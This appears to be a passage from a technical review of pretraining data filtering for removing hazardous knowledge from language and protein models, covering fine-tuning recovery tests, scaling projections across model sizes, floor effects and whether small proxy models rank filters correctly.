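The model size at which the floor appears depends on the task. Recovering the ability to predict the effects of mutations took 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs at 3 billion parameters and 0.6 to 1.2 exaFLOPs at 650 million. Loss gave a usable measure of recovery for the 150-million-parameter model, but on the mutation task that model had already recovered by the first or second checkpoint.

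A recovery test can also have a ceiling. If fine-tuning stops before the filtered model catches up, as it did for O'Brien and colleagues, the result shows only that recovery takes more training than the test included. If neither of two filtered models catches up, their filters can't be ranked by how much training recovery takes, although the models' scores at the last checkpoint may still differ.

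### Choosing checkpoints and budgets for small models

Of the two smallest protein models, more frequent checkpoints would have helped with the 35-million-parameter one but probably not the 8-million-parameter one. At 35 million, the filtered and unfiltered models differed more in loss on viral proteins than on non-viral proteins, so earlier checkpoints might have shown when the viral gap closed. At 8 million, the viral gap was no larger than the non-viral differences, so there may have been no real gap to close. Before timing recovery, a developer should check that the gap is clearly larger than the difference between two controls trained with different seeds.

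Checkpoints work best when each comes at a constant multiple of the previous step count. Thirteen checkpoints, at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 4,096, cover almost the same range as the protein team's ten, and the number of steps the model needs to catch up is always known to within a factor of two. To separate methods whose step counts differ by a factor of 1.5, as those of document filtering and RMU did, the multiple has to be smaller than 1.5. The developer can save many copies of the model during fine-tuning and score only those around the point where it catches up.

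A single retraining step can also be too large for a small model. Rathi and Radford used steps of about 41,000 tokens, less than a sixth the size of the protein team's, which allows a much earlier measurement.

Noise matters more when the gap in loss between the filtered model and the control is small. Suppose each doubling of the fine-tuning steps closes a fifth of the original gap, so any filtered model catches up after five doublings, or 32 steps. Suppose also that the control's loss is off by 0.01 because of its random seed. If the gap is 0.10, each doubling closes 0.02, so the error shifts the measured number of steps to catch up by half a doubling, a factor of 1.4. If the gap is 0.02, each doubling closes 0.004, and the same error shifts the number of steps by two and a half doublings, a factor of 5.7, which could easily reverse the ranking of two filters.

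Reporting the amount of fine-tuning needed to close half the gap reduces this problem. The target lies midway between the two models' starting losses, so an error in the control's loss moves it only half as far. In the example with the small gap, the factor falls from 5.7 to 2.4. Repeating the pretraining with other seeds would also help, but it takes far more compute than repeating the fine-tuning.

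It also helps to run an unlearned copy of the control through the same test, as Rathi and Radford did, to see how fast hidden knowledge returns at that model size. If the copy recovers no faster than the filtered models, the test can't distinguish hidden knowledge from missing knowledge, and the developer needs a larger model or a smaller dose. Rathi and Radford found that the difference between RMU and filtering grew with model size, so a tie in a small model is weak evidence of a tie in a large one.

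The evaluation at each checkpoint should also cover the retain domain. When fine-tuning restored the 650-million-parameter protein model on viral proteins, the model's loss on other proteins rose by 0.011 to 0.026. This rise was larger than the change caused by filtering, but small compared with the gap of about 0.4 that fine-tuning closed. An attacker who only wants the removed knowledge may not mind such damage, but a large rise would mean that the recovered model is not equivalent to the control.

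### Whether larger models need a larger share of their pretraining to recover

Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed fewer fine-tuning tokens as a share of pretraining. The protein team found the opposite and noted the contradiction. Much of the disagreement may come from how the two teams set the amount of pretraining.

Suppose the number of tokens needed for recovery, *R*, grows with the number of parameters, *P*, as a power law:

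*R* ∝ *P*^*β*

The share of pretraining is *R* / *D*, where *D* is the number of pretraining tokens. The protein team used the same *D* for every model, so the share grows as *P*^*β*. Rathi and Radford used about 20 tokens per parameter, so *D* grows in proportion to *P* and the share changes as *P*^(*β* − 1). For any *β* between 0 and 1, the share therefore rises with model size when *D* is fixed and falls when *D* grows in proportion to *P*, although the tokens needed for recovery grow in the same way in both cases. With a *β* of 0.75, a model ten times larger needs 5.6 times as many tokens to recover. Its share is 5.6 times as large if *D* is fixed and 0.56 times as large if *D* grows with the model.

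The protein results fit this explanation. From 150 million to 650 million parameters, the tokens needed for recovery grew by a factor of 2.3 to 4, which puts *β* between about 0.6 and 0.95. From 650 million to 3 billion, the ranges overlap, so the tokens needed may not have grown at all. The compute still grew, because the larger model uses 4.1 times as many operations per token. The evidence that the share rises with size therefore comes mainly from the models up to 650 million parameters.

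The explanation assumes that *R* depends only on model size, which is unlikely. When the protein team compared partly trained versions of its 650-million-parameter models, the gap in loss caused by its broadest filter grew from 0.058 after 25,000 steps to 0.147 after 150,000. More pretraining thus increases the control's advantage, and the filtered model probably needs more tokens to catch up. The fixed budget also gave the smallest protein model about 39,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 105 for the largest.

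Overall, larger models needed more tokens to recover the removed knowledge, although the team had expected them to need fewer because they learn more from each one. They did improve faster per step, but filtering had also left them further behind, which outweighed the faster learning.

The three studies that varied model size therefore asked different questions:

| Study | Pretraining tokens | Fine-tuning | Result as models grow |
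|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | About 20 per parameter | Until the model matches the control | Recovery takes a smaller share of pretraining |
| The protein team | 315 billion at every size | Until the model matches the control | Recovery takes a larger share, at least up to 650 million parameters |
| Roland and colleagues | About 20 per parameter | Half a million tokens at every size | The same dose restores less |

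An attacker's costs depend on how many tokens and how much compute the attack uses, so they can rise even if those amounts fall as a share of pretraining. Developers who run recovery tests should report the absolute numbers alongside the share. To settle the disagreement, someone would have to train a model of each size twice, once on a fixed number of tokens and once on a number proportional to its size, and run the same recovery test on both versions.

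## Training a series of sizes and projecting the trend

A filter that barely changes a small model may still change a large one a great deal. To find out, a developer can train a filtered model and an unfiltered control at each of several sizes, plot the gap between them against training compute, and estimate the slope. If the gaps widen steadily, they can be informative even when each is too small to trust alone, because the slope is estimated from all the pairs.

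Training the largest pair of models takes most of the compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, the four smallest models in Rathi and Radford's series (61, 113, 224 and 521 million parameters) together take about a tenth as much compute as the largest, which has 1.8 billion.

### The gap widens in all three series

On medical text, the loss of Rathi and Radford's filtered models fell more slowly with compute than the loss of their controls. If the control's loss is *a* × *C*^(−*α*) and the filtered model's is *b* × *C*^(−*β*), the compute slowdown is

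slowdown = (*b* / *a*)^(1/*α*) × *C*^(1 − *β*/*α*)

If the two exponents are equal, the slowdown is the same at every size. If *β* is half of *α*, the slowdown grows with the square root of compute, which is about a 30-fold increase over the 870-fold compute range of this series. If *β* is zero, the filtered models don't improve and the slowdown grows in proportion to compute.

The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering. At 1.8 billion parameters, it was over 7,000-fold for replacing medical tokens and about 30-fold for removing documents. The larger figure probably relies on extrapolation, so the direction of the trend is more certain than its magnitude. The slowdown can't grow faster than compute unless the filtered models get worse as they grow, so a 7,000-fold slowdown in the largest model implies at least an 8-fold slowdown in the smallest.

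Roland and colleagues found the same trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger filtered models fell further behind the control on the three removed subjects but stayed about level with it on general text and on virology, which the filter kept.

In that series, filtering also removed more specialist text from the larger models' training data, because the control's data contained about 100 times as much of it at 5 billion parameters as at 50 million. The protein models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* all trained on the same number of tokens, and the rise in loss on viral proteins still grew from 0.006 at 8 million parameters to 0.173 at 3 billion. Model size alone can therefore widen the gap. Longer training also widened it in models of a fixed size.

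The damage to other knowledge did not grow in the same way. In an equivalence test, the effect of filtering on non-viral proteins was within 0.02 of zero.

### A floor effect in the protein series

The protein models also show how a test can miss a filter's effect until the models are large enough. Filtering significantly lowered the correlation on viral mutations only at 650 million parameters (by 0.068) and 3 billion (by 0.124), although loss had already risen in smaller models. A developer who stopped at 150 million parameters and used only the mutation test would have found no evidence that the filter worked.

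Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the control's correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196, while the filtered model's rose by 0.071. The floor in this test is the level a model can reach by learning from non-viral proteins alone, which may be well above zero. The small controls were already close to that level, so filtering could not lower their scores much.

The same pattern appears across virus families within one model size. The control predicted retroviruses best, with a loss of 1.05 at 3 billion parameters against 1.64 for the next-best family, and filtering did the most damage to its retrovirus predictions. Across families, a lower control loss went with a larger rise after filtering (a correlation of about −0.5 at both 650 million and 3 billion parameters, with the broadest filter). The protein team measured the control's loss and the damage on separate halves of the test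 sequences so that chance errors in the control's loss could not create this correlation.

On the mutation test at 3 billion parameters, the results for individual families were:

| Virus family | Laboratory tests | Change in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Retroviruses | 6 | −0.342 |
| Flaviviruses | 3 | −0.294 |
| The influenza family | 9 | −0.018 |
| Siphoviruses, which infect bacteria | 5 | −0.010 |
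| All viral tests | 31 | −0.124 |

Six retrovirus tests account for about half of the total fall. Retroviruses are also the only family for which the team is confident of a fall, since the flavivirus figure comes from three tests. An average that worsens with size may therefore reflect one subject rising above the floor while others remain there. For the influenza family, the control may still have learned too little for a loss to show, or it may rely mostly on what it learned from other proteins. Plotting each subject separately would at least show which ones contribute to the slope.

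### Why larger models lose more

Roland and colleagues speculate that small models mostly learn the general structure of language, which the text that the filter keeps teaches just as well. They suggest that once a larger model has learned most of that structure, more of its further improvement comes from learning the subject itself, which only the control can do.

The protein results fit the idea. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the filtered models improved 36% as much as the control on viral mutations (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%) and 99% as much on non-viral mutations. About a third of the control's progress on viral proteins seems to transfer from other proteins, and the rest to depend on the removed data. The gap in correlation at 150 million parameters was only about a sixth of the gap at the largest size, which also fits the idea.

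How much knowledge transfers also depends on the task. At the two largest model sizes, filtering did less harm to predictions of whether a mutated viral protein stays stable than to predictions of how well it works. The protein team takes this as a sign that more of the knowledge needed to judge stability carries over from non-viral proteins.

Gu and colleagues' account of limited capacity could explain the order of learning. A small model gains more by storing patterns that help with all text than by storing facts that help with a fraction of a percent of it. A more direct test would score ordinary words and specialist terms separately at every size. If the explanation is right, the control should improve mostly on ordinary words at the smaller sizes, then pull ahead of the filtered model on specialist terms at the larger ones.

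### Projecting to a model ten times larger

Suppose filtering raises the loss on the forget domain by 0.050 at 100 million parameters, 0.070 at 200 million and 0.098 at 400 million. This increase grows 1.4-fold with each doubling of size. If that trend continues, the increase will reach 0.30 at 4 billion parameters, ten times the largest size tested.

Suppose also that chance moves each measured gap by about 10%. The standard error of the projection, in logarithms, is

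SE = *σ* × √(1/*n* + (*x*₀ − *x̄*)² / Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²)

Here *σ* is the error in the logarithm of each gap (0.1), *n* is the number of sizes, the *x*ᵢ are the logarithms of the sizes tested, *x̄* is their average, and *x*₀ is the logarithm of the target size. The projection's error grows with the distance between the target and the middle of the tested sizes.

| Parameters | Projected gap | 95% range |
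|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.10 | 0.08–0.12 |
| 1 billion | 0.15 | 0.11–0.22 |
| 4 billion | 0.30 | 0.16–0.55 |
| 40 billion | 0.92 | 0.32–2.7 |

These ranges are too narrow unless the developer already knows the 10% error from repeated runs. With one run per model, the developer has to estimate that error from how far the three points lie from the line. Fitting a line to three points leaves only one degree of freedom, so the multiplier for a 95% range rises from 1.96 to 12.7. If the estimated error were also 10%, the range at 4 billion parameters would be 0.006 to 16, which is too wide to rule out much.

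Spreading the sizes further apart makes the projection more precise. Testing models with 40, 126 and 400 million parameters instead would cut the standard error at 4 billion by almost a third and take less compute. But the smallest pair would then be more likely to be at the floor, where the gap is mostly noise.

### Choosing the wrong curve

The ranges in the table also assume that the gap follows a power law. A developer can check this assumption with the protein models, because their gap at 3 billion parameters is known. The table shows the gap a developer would have projected at that size by fitting a power law or a logarithmic curve to three smaller sizes. Each time the size doubles, the power law multiplies the gap by a constant factor, while the logarithmic curve adds a constant amount.

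| Sizes used, in millions of parameters | Power law | Logarithmic curve | Measured gap at 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 35 and 150 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.173 |
| 35, 150 and 650 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.173 |

A power law fitted to the three smallest sizes overestimates the gap more than fivefold, partly because the gap at 8 million parameters is only 0.006, no larger than the differences on non-viral proteins. On a logarithmic scale, such a small value makes the fitted line much steeper. The logarithmic curve did better, but a developer with only the small models would have had no good way to predict this.

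It may also be the wrong choice elsewhere, even though it worked here. The larger protein models had not finished learning. The protein team trained its models for 150,000 steps, while the published ESM-2 models it copied were trained for 500,000. The team's control had a higher loss than the published model, by 0.076 at 650 million parameters and 0.125 at 3 billion. The effect of filtering was still growing when training stopped, so the curve may have flattened partly because the large models needed more training.

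Expressing the gap as a slowdown makes the projection more sensitive to errors in the fitted exponents. Suppose the control's exponent is 0.05 and the filtered model's is 0.025. A tenfold larger model takes 100 times the compute at a fixed number of tokens per parameter, so the slowdown grows by a factor of 100^0.5, or 10. If the filtered model's exponent is instead 0.020, the factor is 16, and if it is 0.030, the factor is 6. The same error of 0.005 changes the predicted loss by only 2.3% over that range.

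### Differences in training between sizes

Ideally, the models in a series differ only in size and the data budget that goes with it, but larger models also need different settings. Roland and colleagues searched for good learning rates and batch sizes at 50 to 400 million parameters, then projected them to the larger models. If the projected settings suited the control better than the filtered model, part of the gap between the two would come from the settings.

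The way the software combined batches of text also changed partway through the series. Below 5 billion parameters, the filtered models used a different method from the control, while at 5 billion both used the same one. In a check on 200-million-parameter models, the choice of method barely affected results on the removed subjects for GRAM or for a technique that adds small sets of parameters after training. The change therefore probably doesn't explain the trend, but the check did not include filtering.

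Roland and colleagues' published intervals cover variation between runs of the filtered model but not uncertainty in the control's curve. The team trained the 2- and 5-billion-parameter models only once, so these have no intervals, even though points at the end of a series influence its slope most. If a developer can do only a few extra runs, repeating the largest pair improves the projection more than repeating one in the middle.

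Ordinary loss can be very predictable. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) cites a team that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models that used a thousandth of the compute. But it also cites several findings that scaling laws hold only while the mix of training data stays the same. Filtering changes the mix, so the filtered models need their own curve, and a new filtering threshold or classifier may need another.

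### Knowledge that appears late

The measured slope may be zero if every model in the series is too small to have started learning the subject. Gu and colleagues found that models below a certain size memorised almost none of the invented biographies in their training data. If a developer had filtered out the biographies and compared three pairs of filtered and unfiltered models below that size, the gap would have been about zero in each pair, and the projected gap for larger models would have been about zero too. The filter would have seemed useless at every size, even though it would remove most of the facts that a larger model learns.

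They also tried a projection that failed. They measured how much training models with 70 million parameters needed to recall 40% of the facts when biographies made up at least 30% of the text, then projected the trend to smaller shares. At 25%, the models needed more than 2.9 times as much training as a power law predicted, and more than twice as much as an exponential curve predicted.

König and colleagues make the general point that researchers cannot use small models to study a behaviour that appears only in larger ones. More small runs would make the estimated slope more precise, but only a larger experiment can show whether the trend continues.

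The size at which models start to learn a subject is sometimes predictable. In Gu and colleagues' theory, the frequency of the rarest subject a model can learn follows a power law in model size, and they found the same relationship for facts from Wikipedia. A developer could measure when models of several sizes begin to learn common facts in the forget domain, and use that trend to estimate the size needed for rarer ones. This would give a rough idea of how large the proxies have to be for a flat slope to be informative.

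### Learning from what the filter missed

Every filter misses some of the text it targets, and larger models can learn from fewer examples. Rathi and Radford therefore warn that the trend might reverse, with sufficiently large models learning a dangerous capability from the few documents the filter misses. Their argument for aggressive filtering relies on the same ability, because they expect large models to learn harmless subjects well from whatever related text remains.

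The capacity model of Gu and colleagues gives a rough estimate of where a reversal might begin. A language model learns a rare subject only if the subject makes up a large enough share of the training text, and that threshold falls as 1 / *M*^(1 + *α*), where *M* is the model's capacity. If a filter catches 98% of the hazardous text, the subject becomes 50 times rarer, and with an *α* of 0.3, a model needs about 20 times the capacity to learn it (50^(1/1.3)). If the control starts to learn the subject at 1 billion parameters, the gap would widen until about 20 billion, then narrow as the filtered model starts to learn the subject too. For values of *α* between 0.1 and 0.5, that point ranges from 35 billion down to 14 billion.

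This estimate assumes that capacity grows in proportion to parameters and that the text the filter misses contains the same facts as the text it removes, but less often. If the filter misses only introductory material, the advanced knowledge may never return. Real subjects also mix common and rare facts, so any catching up would probably be gradual.

None of the three series shows a reversal so far, even with filters that let a lot through. Rathi and Radford's document filter flagged 18% of documents, but according to their token classifier, 37% of documents were more than a tenth medical. At least 19% of documents were therefore more than a tenth medical and still passed the filter. Even so, the slowdown from document filtering kept growing up to 1.8 billion parameters. The documents that the filter missed may be one reason the slowdown grew so much less than with token filtering.

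At any given model size, a filter is less effective when it misses some of the text it should remove. Roland and colleagues hid half the labels in the training data of models with 400 million parameters, so the filter missed about half of the specialist text. The filtered model predicted the removed subjects as well as the control did 85% of the way through the control's training. With GRAM, which routes each subject into its own block of parameters, the model only matched the control at 60% of the way through.

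*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) measures such leaks by how much forget-domain text an ordinary model would need to learn as much about the subject. Leakage is that amount divided by the amount of missed text. Filtering always has a leakage of 1, because the filtered model trains normally on the text the filter missed. The paper's own method confines knowledge of a subject to a small set of parameters that developers can later delete. In one test with 144 million tokens of unlabelled forget-domain text, the model learned only as much as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, a leakage of about 0.007. Leakage fell as the models grew, but the largest had only 64 million parameters.

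The effect of filtering for quality can reverse as models get larger. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* compared a 670-million-token sample of web text with five filtered versions of it. At 15 million parameters, models trained on the full sample did worse than those trained on four of the filtered versions and seemed unlikely to catch up. At 330 million parameters and above, models trained on the full sample beat those trained on any of the five after enough training. Large models also benefited from extra documents with the words in random order, perhaps because words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together. The study trained models on many repetitions of a small data set and did not test hazardous knowledge, but it shows that larger models can learn from text too poor to help smaller ones.

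*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as unresolved whether larger, more efficient learners need more extensive filtering. Small models could provide some evidence if developers deliberately left more of the forget-domain text in the training data. In the capacity model, leaving in 20% of that text instead of 2% moves the turning point from 20 times to about 3.4 times the size at which the control starts learning. If the control starts learning at 100 million parameters, the gap should begin to narrow at about 340 million, which takes little compute to test. Repeating the series with 10% and 5% left in would show whether the turning point moves as predicted.

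### Results near 7 billion parameters

The largest published comparison of matched filtered and unfiltered language models seems to be the one by O'Brien and colleagues, at 6.9 billion parameters. It shows that filtering works on weapons-related biology at that size, but results at one size can't establish a trend. Rathi and Radford call for studies beyond 7 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues say they have not verified that their trend continues in the largest models that companies train. Released models don't provide the missing evidence because their documentation often omits how much data the developer filtered, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out.

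The 6.9-billion-parameter models could still be used to test the method. Someone could train pairs at about 69, 220 and 690 million parameters with the same data, filters and number of tokens per parameter, and project the gap in loss to 6.9 billion. All six small runs would take about 2% of the compute of one large run. The large models already exist, so checking the projection would only require measuring their loss on the same text. A match would support projecting tenfold for that filter and subject, but there would be no models yet to check a further tenfold projection, to 69 billion parameters.

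## Whether small models pick the right filter for a large one

A developer comparing two filters may want to know how much knowledge each would remove from a large model, or only which would remove more. Estimating the amount requires projecting from smaller models, and the projection can easily be off by a factor of two at ten times the tested size. Choosing the better filter only requires that their ranking stays the same as models grow. If filter A raises the loss on the forget domain more than filter B at every size, a test on a small model can show that A is better even when nobody can predict how well A will work on a large one.

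Choosing also takes less precision than proving that the filters differ. The better filter gets the better score with

probability = Φ(*d* / SE)

Here *d* is the true difference between the two scores, SE is its standard error, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 50% for no difference and 84% for a difference of one standard error. Suppose a control scores 27% on the 868 cleaned WMDP questions, one filter removes all its knowledge of the subject, and another removes half. The filtered models' true scores are then 25% and 26%, and the standard error of the difference is between 1.5 and 2.1 points, depending on how much pairing the questions reduces it. The model with the better filter gets the lower score 68% to 75% of the time, but a significance test would detect the difference at most about 10% of the time.

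This calculation assumes that the better filter for the small model is also better for the large one. The main evidence for this comes from studies that rank training data in general.

### How often small runs rank training data correctly

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained models on 25 different sets of text to see how often a small model picks the set that is better for a large one. The sets included well-known web collections, mixtures of them, and versions with stricter quality filters or with a whole source, such as code, removed. The models came in 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and were trained with three random seeds and 100 tokens per parameter. The team ranked the sets by how well the 1-billion-parameter models did on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, then checked how many of the 300 pairs a smaller model put in the same order, where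 guessing would get half right.

Models with 150 million parameters got about 80% of pairs right, using about 2% of the compute of the full-size runs. When the team scored the small models by the probabilities they gave to the answers, 0.01% of the compute (roughly what a 10-million-parameter model needs) was enough to get more than 80% of pairs right on MMLU, the ARC science exams, HellaSwag (a test of everyday situations) and two coding tests.

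Ranking training sets at a single model size cannot predict that one will overtake another as models grow. Fitting a trend through several sizes could in principle predict this, but none of the eight methods that Magnusson and colleagues tried led to better decisions than single-size ranking for the same compute. The measured trends often crossed, though the team found it hard to tell real crossings from noise.

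The ARC Easy test ranked training sets reliably with a hundred-thousandth of the compute, while BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was almost useless until the models were close to full size. A test ranks training sets well when scores differ widely between training sets but vary little between seeds.

Small models also ranked data poorly for mathematics. On two maths tests, the rankings were close to chance whichever score the team used for the small models. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) found that small models' results on a maths benchmark were noisy and could move in the wrong direction. The paper's own scoring method, designed for reasoning, ranked 80.8% of pairs correctly for a 1.2-billion-parameter model. A standard test on small models may therefore rank filters badly for dangerous abilities that depend on long chains of reasoning, even if it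 ranks them well for factual knowledge.

### Useful rankings from models at chance

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) found that a small model's loss on a test can help rank training data even when the model answers no better than chance. They trained models of several sizes on ten sets of text and measured the loss on six test sets. Across the ten training sets, the losses of 57-million-parameter models correlated strongly with those of 760-million-parameter models, which used 175 times as much compute. On HellaSwag and COPA, a test of cause and effect, the correlation with the large model was strong even for some small models that did no better than guessing.

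The smallest models had 40 million parameters and used 370 times less compute than the largest. According to the paper's introduction, models this small tend to predict larger ones poorly, but in the detailed results the correlation was weak on only two of the six test sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA. However, TriviaQA is a quiz of general facts and probably the closest of the six to a test of specialist knowledge.

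These results suggest that a developer may still be able to rank filters when accuracy is at the floor, as long as the loss responds to the data and is measured on relevant text. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that small models' loss on generic text correlates poorly with performance on downstream tasks.

The best probability measure is less clear for filters than for training data in general. On five of the ten benchmarks in *DataDecide*, the raw probability of the correct answer, or of all the answers together, gave better rankings at small sizes than accuracy. The normalised probability, which compares the correct answer with the wrong ones, had no such advantage. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the total probability of all the answers may reflect how much text on the subject a model has seen. A filter is meant to reduce the amount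 of that text, so raw probability could be a sensitive measure of its effect. But a filter that removed only technical terms and left the facts in plain language would also lower raw probability, so developers should be suspicious of a filter that beats others only on that measure.

### Training settings that reverse a ranking

How two training sets rank can also depend on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared DCLM, a large web collection, with a version of it with more of the repeated text removed. Models with 125 million parameters did better when trained on DCLM at one common learning rate, but did better on the other version at a slightly higher rate.

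They explain this with an approximation of how one training step changes the loss on a test text:

change in loss ≈ −*η* × (*g*_test · *g*) + (*η*² / 2) × (*g*ᵀ*Hg*)

Here *η* is the learning rate, *g* and *g*_test are the gradients of the loss on the training text and the test text, and *H* describes the curvature of the test loss. The first term is large when the two texts push the parameters in the same direction. The second depends on the square of the learning rate, so it matters little when the learning rate is small. Suppose *g*_test · *g* is 1.0 for dataset A and 0.9 for dataset B, and *g*ᵀ*Hg* is 4 for A and 1 for B. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0098 and B by 0.0090. At 0.1, A lowers it by 0.080 and B by 0.085, so the order reverses.

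Developers normally tune a large model's learning rate to its data. Wang and colleagues ranked 23 training sets by how well large models performed when tuned this way. When small models were trained at standard learning rates, their ranking of the sets had a correlation below 0.75 with the large models' ranking (1 is perfect agreement). Training at a tenth to a hundredth of the usual rate raised the correlation above 0.92 for three kinds of small model. Wang and colleagues point out that *DataDecide* used the same settings for every training set, so its 80% figure might not hold for large models with settings tuned to each set.

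The low learning rate is useful for comparing filters because the first term of the formula, applied to forget-domain text, measures how much the remaining training text still resembles that subject, which a filter should reduce. But a model that takes tiny steps may never learn rare facts, so the comparison could miss differences that appear only once a model memorises them. The low rate may also be less necessary when two filters leave nearly the same text, since the same training settings should suit both. Mismatched settings are likely to be a greater problem when one filter removes 3% of tokens and another removes half.

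Repeating text can have a similar effect. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports that repeating Wikipedia-derived text 36 times gave a lower loss than 24 times in models with 35 million parameters, but that at 80 million parameters the loss was 0.139 lower with 24 repetitions. A stricter filter leaves less text, and a developer who repeats what remains to make up the difference is testing the repetition along with the filter. Drawing replacement documents from a larger pool, as Chen and colleagues did, avoids this.

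### What models gain and what they lose

These studies mostly rank data by how much models learn from it, whereas a developer wants to rank filters by how much they keep models from learning. In one sense these are the same problem, because each filter produces a training set, and the better filter is the one whose set leaves a model knowing less about the forget domain. If a small model's loss on medical text ranks training sets reliably, reversing that ranking also ranks medical filters.

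Both studies include some datasets with material removed. Of the 25 datasets in *DataDecide*, one leaves out code, one leaves out code and mathematics, one leaves out Reddit posts, and one leaves out a collection of instructions. Six of the 23 datasets that Wang and colleagues used each leave out one part of the Pile, a large mixed collection. But neither study compares several ways of removing the same subject, which is the choice a developer faces.

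Two filters for the same subject also produce data that is much more alike than most of these training sets. For example, the term-list and mixed filters of O'Brien and colleagues treated the first 500 billion training tokens identically and differed only in the last 50 billion. A test that can distinguish Wikipedia from ordinary web pages may be far too coarse to compare such similar filters, so the 80% figure is probably too high for filters.

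The problem is worse for rare subjects. Gu and colleagues warn that the best data mix for a large model may not be the best for a small one, because a small model may learn nothing from a rare subject. Their capacity model, used earlier to estimate when a filtered model would start to catch up, also shows how a small test could make the wrong filter look better. Suppose filter A catches 98% of the hazardous text, filter B catches 90%, and the unfiltered control starts to learn the subject at 100 million parameters. With an exponent of 0.3, a model trained with filter B starts to learn it at about 590 million parameters, and one trained with filter A at about 2 billion.

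Below 100 million parameters, no model learns the subject, so all filters look useless. Between 100 and 590 million, both filters look perfect. A developer who tested only in that range would probably choose the one that did less damage to the retain domain, likely filter B because it removes less. At 1 billion parameters, filter B would fail while filter A still worked. Real subjects have no single threshold, but the example shows why a tie on the forget domain is weak evidence that two filters are equally good.

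### Classifier accuracy as a substitute for training

It would be much cheaper to choose filters by how well their classifiers label documents. Developers commonly summarise this with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Chen and colleagues compared several ways of detecting weapons-related text, including a large prompted model, a small fine-tuned model, a simple word-based classifier and a list of names. The prompted model had the highest F1 score, 0.96 out of a possible 1, followed by the fine-tuned model at 0.94. Running the prompted model on all the training text would have cost too much, so they used the fine-tuned model for the main scan and tried adding the prompted model as a second step.

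This combination slightly raised the score on hazardous knowledge, though the rise may be noise. If each accuracy has an error of 0.4 points and the control is 8.7 points above chance, a relative score near 1 has an error of about 0.07. The combination's failure to lower the score is more informative, because the fine-tuned model alone removed a third of the margin above chance. Adding the list of names to the fine-tuned model didn't consistently improve results either, so the team chose the fine-tuned model alone.

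One possible explanation is that the second step cleared too many documents. If it reviewed only documents the first step had flagged, as in the pipeline of O'Brien and colleagues, it could only reduce the number removed. The team also checked flagged documents by hand and found that they contained the intended material. Such a check measures precision but can't reveal hazardous documents the filter missed.

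F1 scores from other studies are also poor predictors of how well a filter works:

| Filter | F1 of the classifier | Effect of filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fine-tuned model, with the prompted model as a second step | 0.96 for the prompted model | No reduction in hazardous knowledge |
| Anthropic's fine-tuned model alone | 0.94 | A third of the margin above chance removed |
| Medical documents | 0.94 | Compute slowdown of about 30 |
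| Medical tokens, replaced | 0.89 | Compute slowdown of over 7,000 |
| Term list for weapons-related biology | 0.61 | About half the margin above chance removed |

The scores cannot be compared directly because they come from different test sets, and labelling tokens is a different task from labelling documents. The term list did well as a filter despite its low F1 score because it caught 98% of the hazardous documents. F1 weights precision and recall equally, but recall may matter much more in a filter for dangerous knowledge. F1 also depends on the test documents. The term list scored 0.73 on a set based on scientific papers and 0.61 after the team added web pages.

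Within one study, classifier accuracy can still be a good guide to filter quality. Rathi and Radford filtered the same training text with six token classifiers and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the results. They set each classifier to flag 20% of tokens, so that no filter had an advantage from removing more text. The more accurate classifiers generally made better filters. One of their test sets came entirely from FineWeb-Edu, the collection they were filtering, whereas Anthropic's team had graded its classifiers on synthetic answers to exam questions. Testing classifiers on a sample of the real training text seems to be the safer way to choose which filters to try, but confirming the choice still requires training a model.

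Small differences in accuracy can matter a great deal when a classifier is already good. Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels at random to simulate mistakes. The classifier was 89% accurate, so flipping a share *r* of the labels gives

error rate = 1 − 0.89 × (1 − *r*) − 0.11 × *r*

Flipping 5% of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. Increases in the error rate did the most harm when it was low, and further increases did progressively less. A small difference in accuracy may therefore matter when choosing between two good classifiers to use as filters, but hardly at all when choosing between two poor ones.

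### Token filters, document filters and thresholds

The clearest evidence that tests on small models can identify the better filter comes from the same team's series of medical models. Token filtering slowed learning more than document filtering at every size from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. A developer who tested only the smallest models would have picked the same method as one who tested the largest, using about a thousandth of the compute. At 521 million parameters, token filtering also had a smaller side effect on biology than document filtering, at thresholds that removed from 3% to 50% of tokens.

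The choice was easy in this case because token filtering both removed more hazardous knowledge and preserved more useful knowledge. Often one filter is better at removing hazardous knowledge and the other at preserving useful knowledge. The developer then has to weigh the two effects by their sizes in the large model, so a ranking on the forget domain alone is not enough. One way to simplify the choice is to adjust each filter's threshold until both do equal damage to the retain domain, then compare their effects on the forget domain.

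Experiments on small models also showed that token filtering works better when it starts early. In models of up to 521 million parameters, leaving the first 40% of training unfiltered made it about ten times less effective, a difference large enough to detect easily in small-scale experiments.

Other differences between filters grow with model size. Rathi and Radford trained some token classifiers on labels for whole documents or sentences instead of individual tokens. The resulting filters were only slightly worse, but the gap widened as the models grew. A developer who saw little difference at 61 million parameters might choose the cheaper labels and end up with a filter that works less well than expected on the large model.

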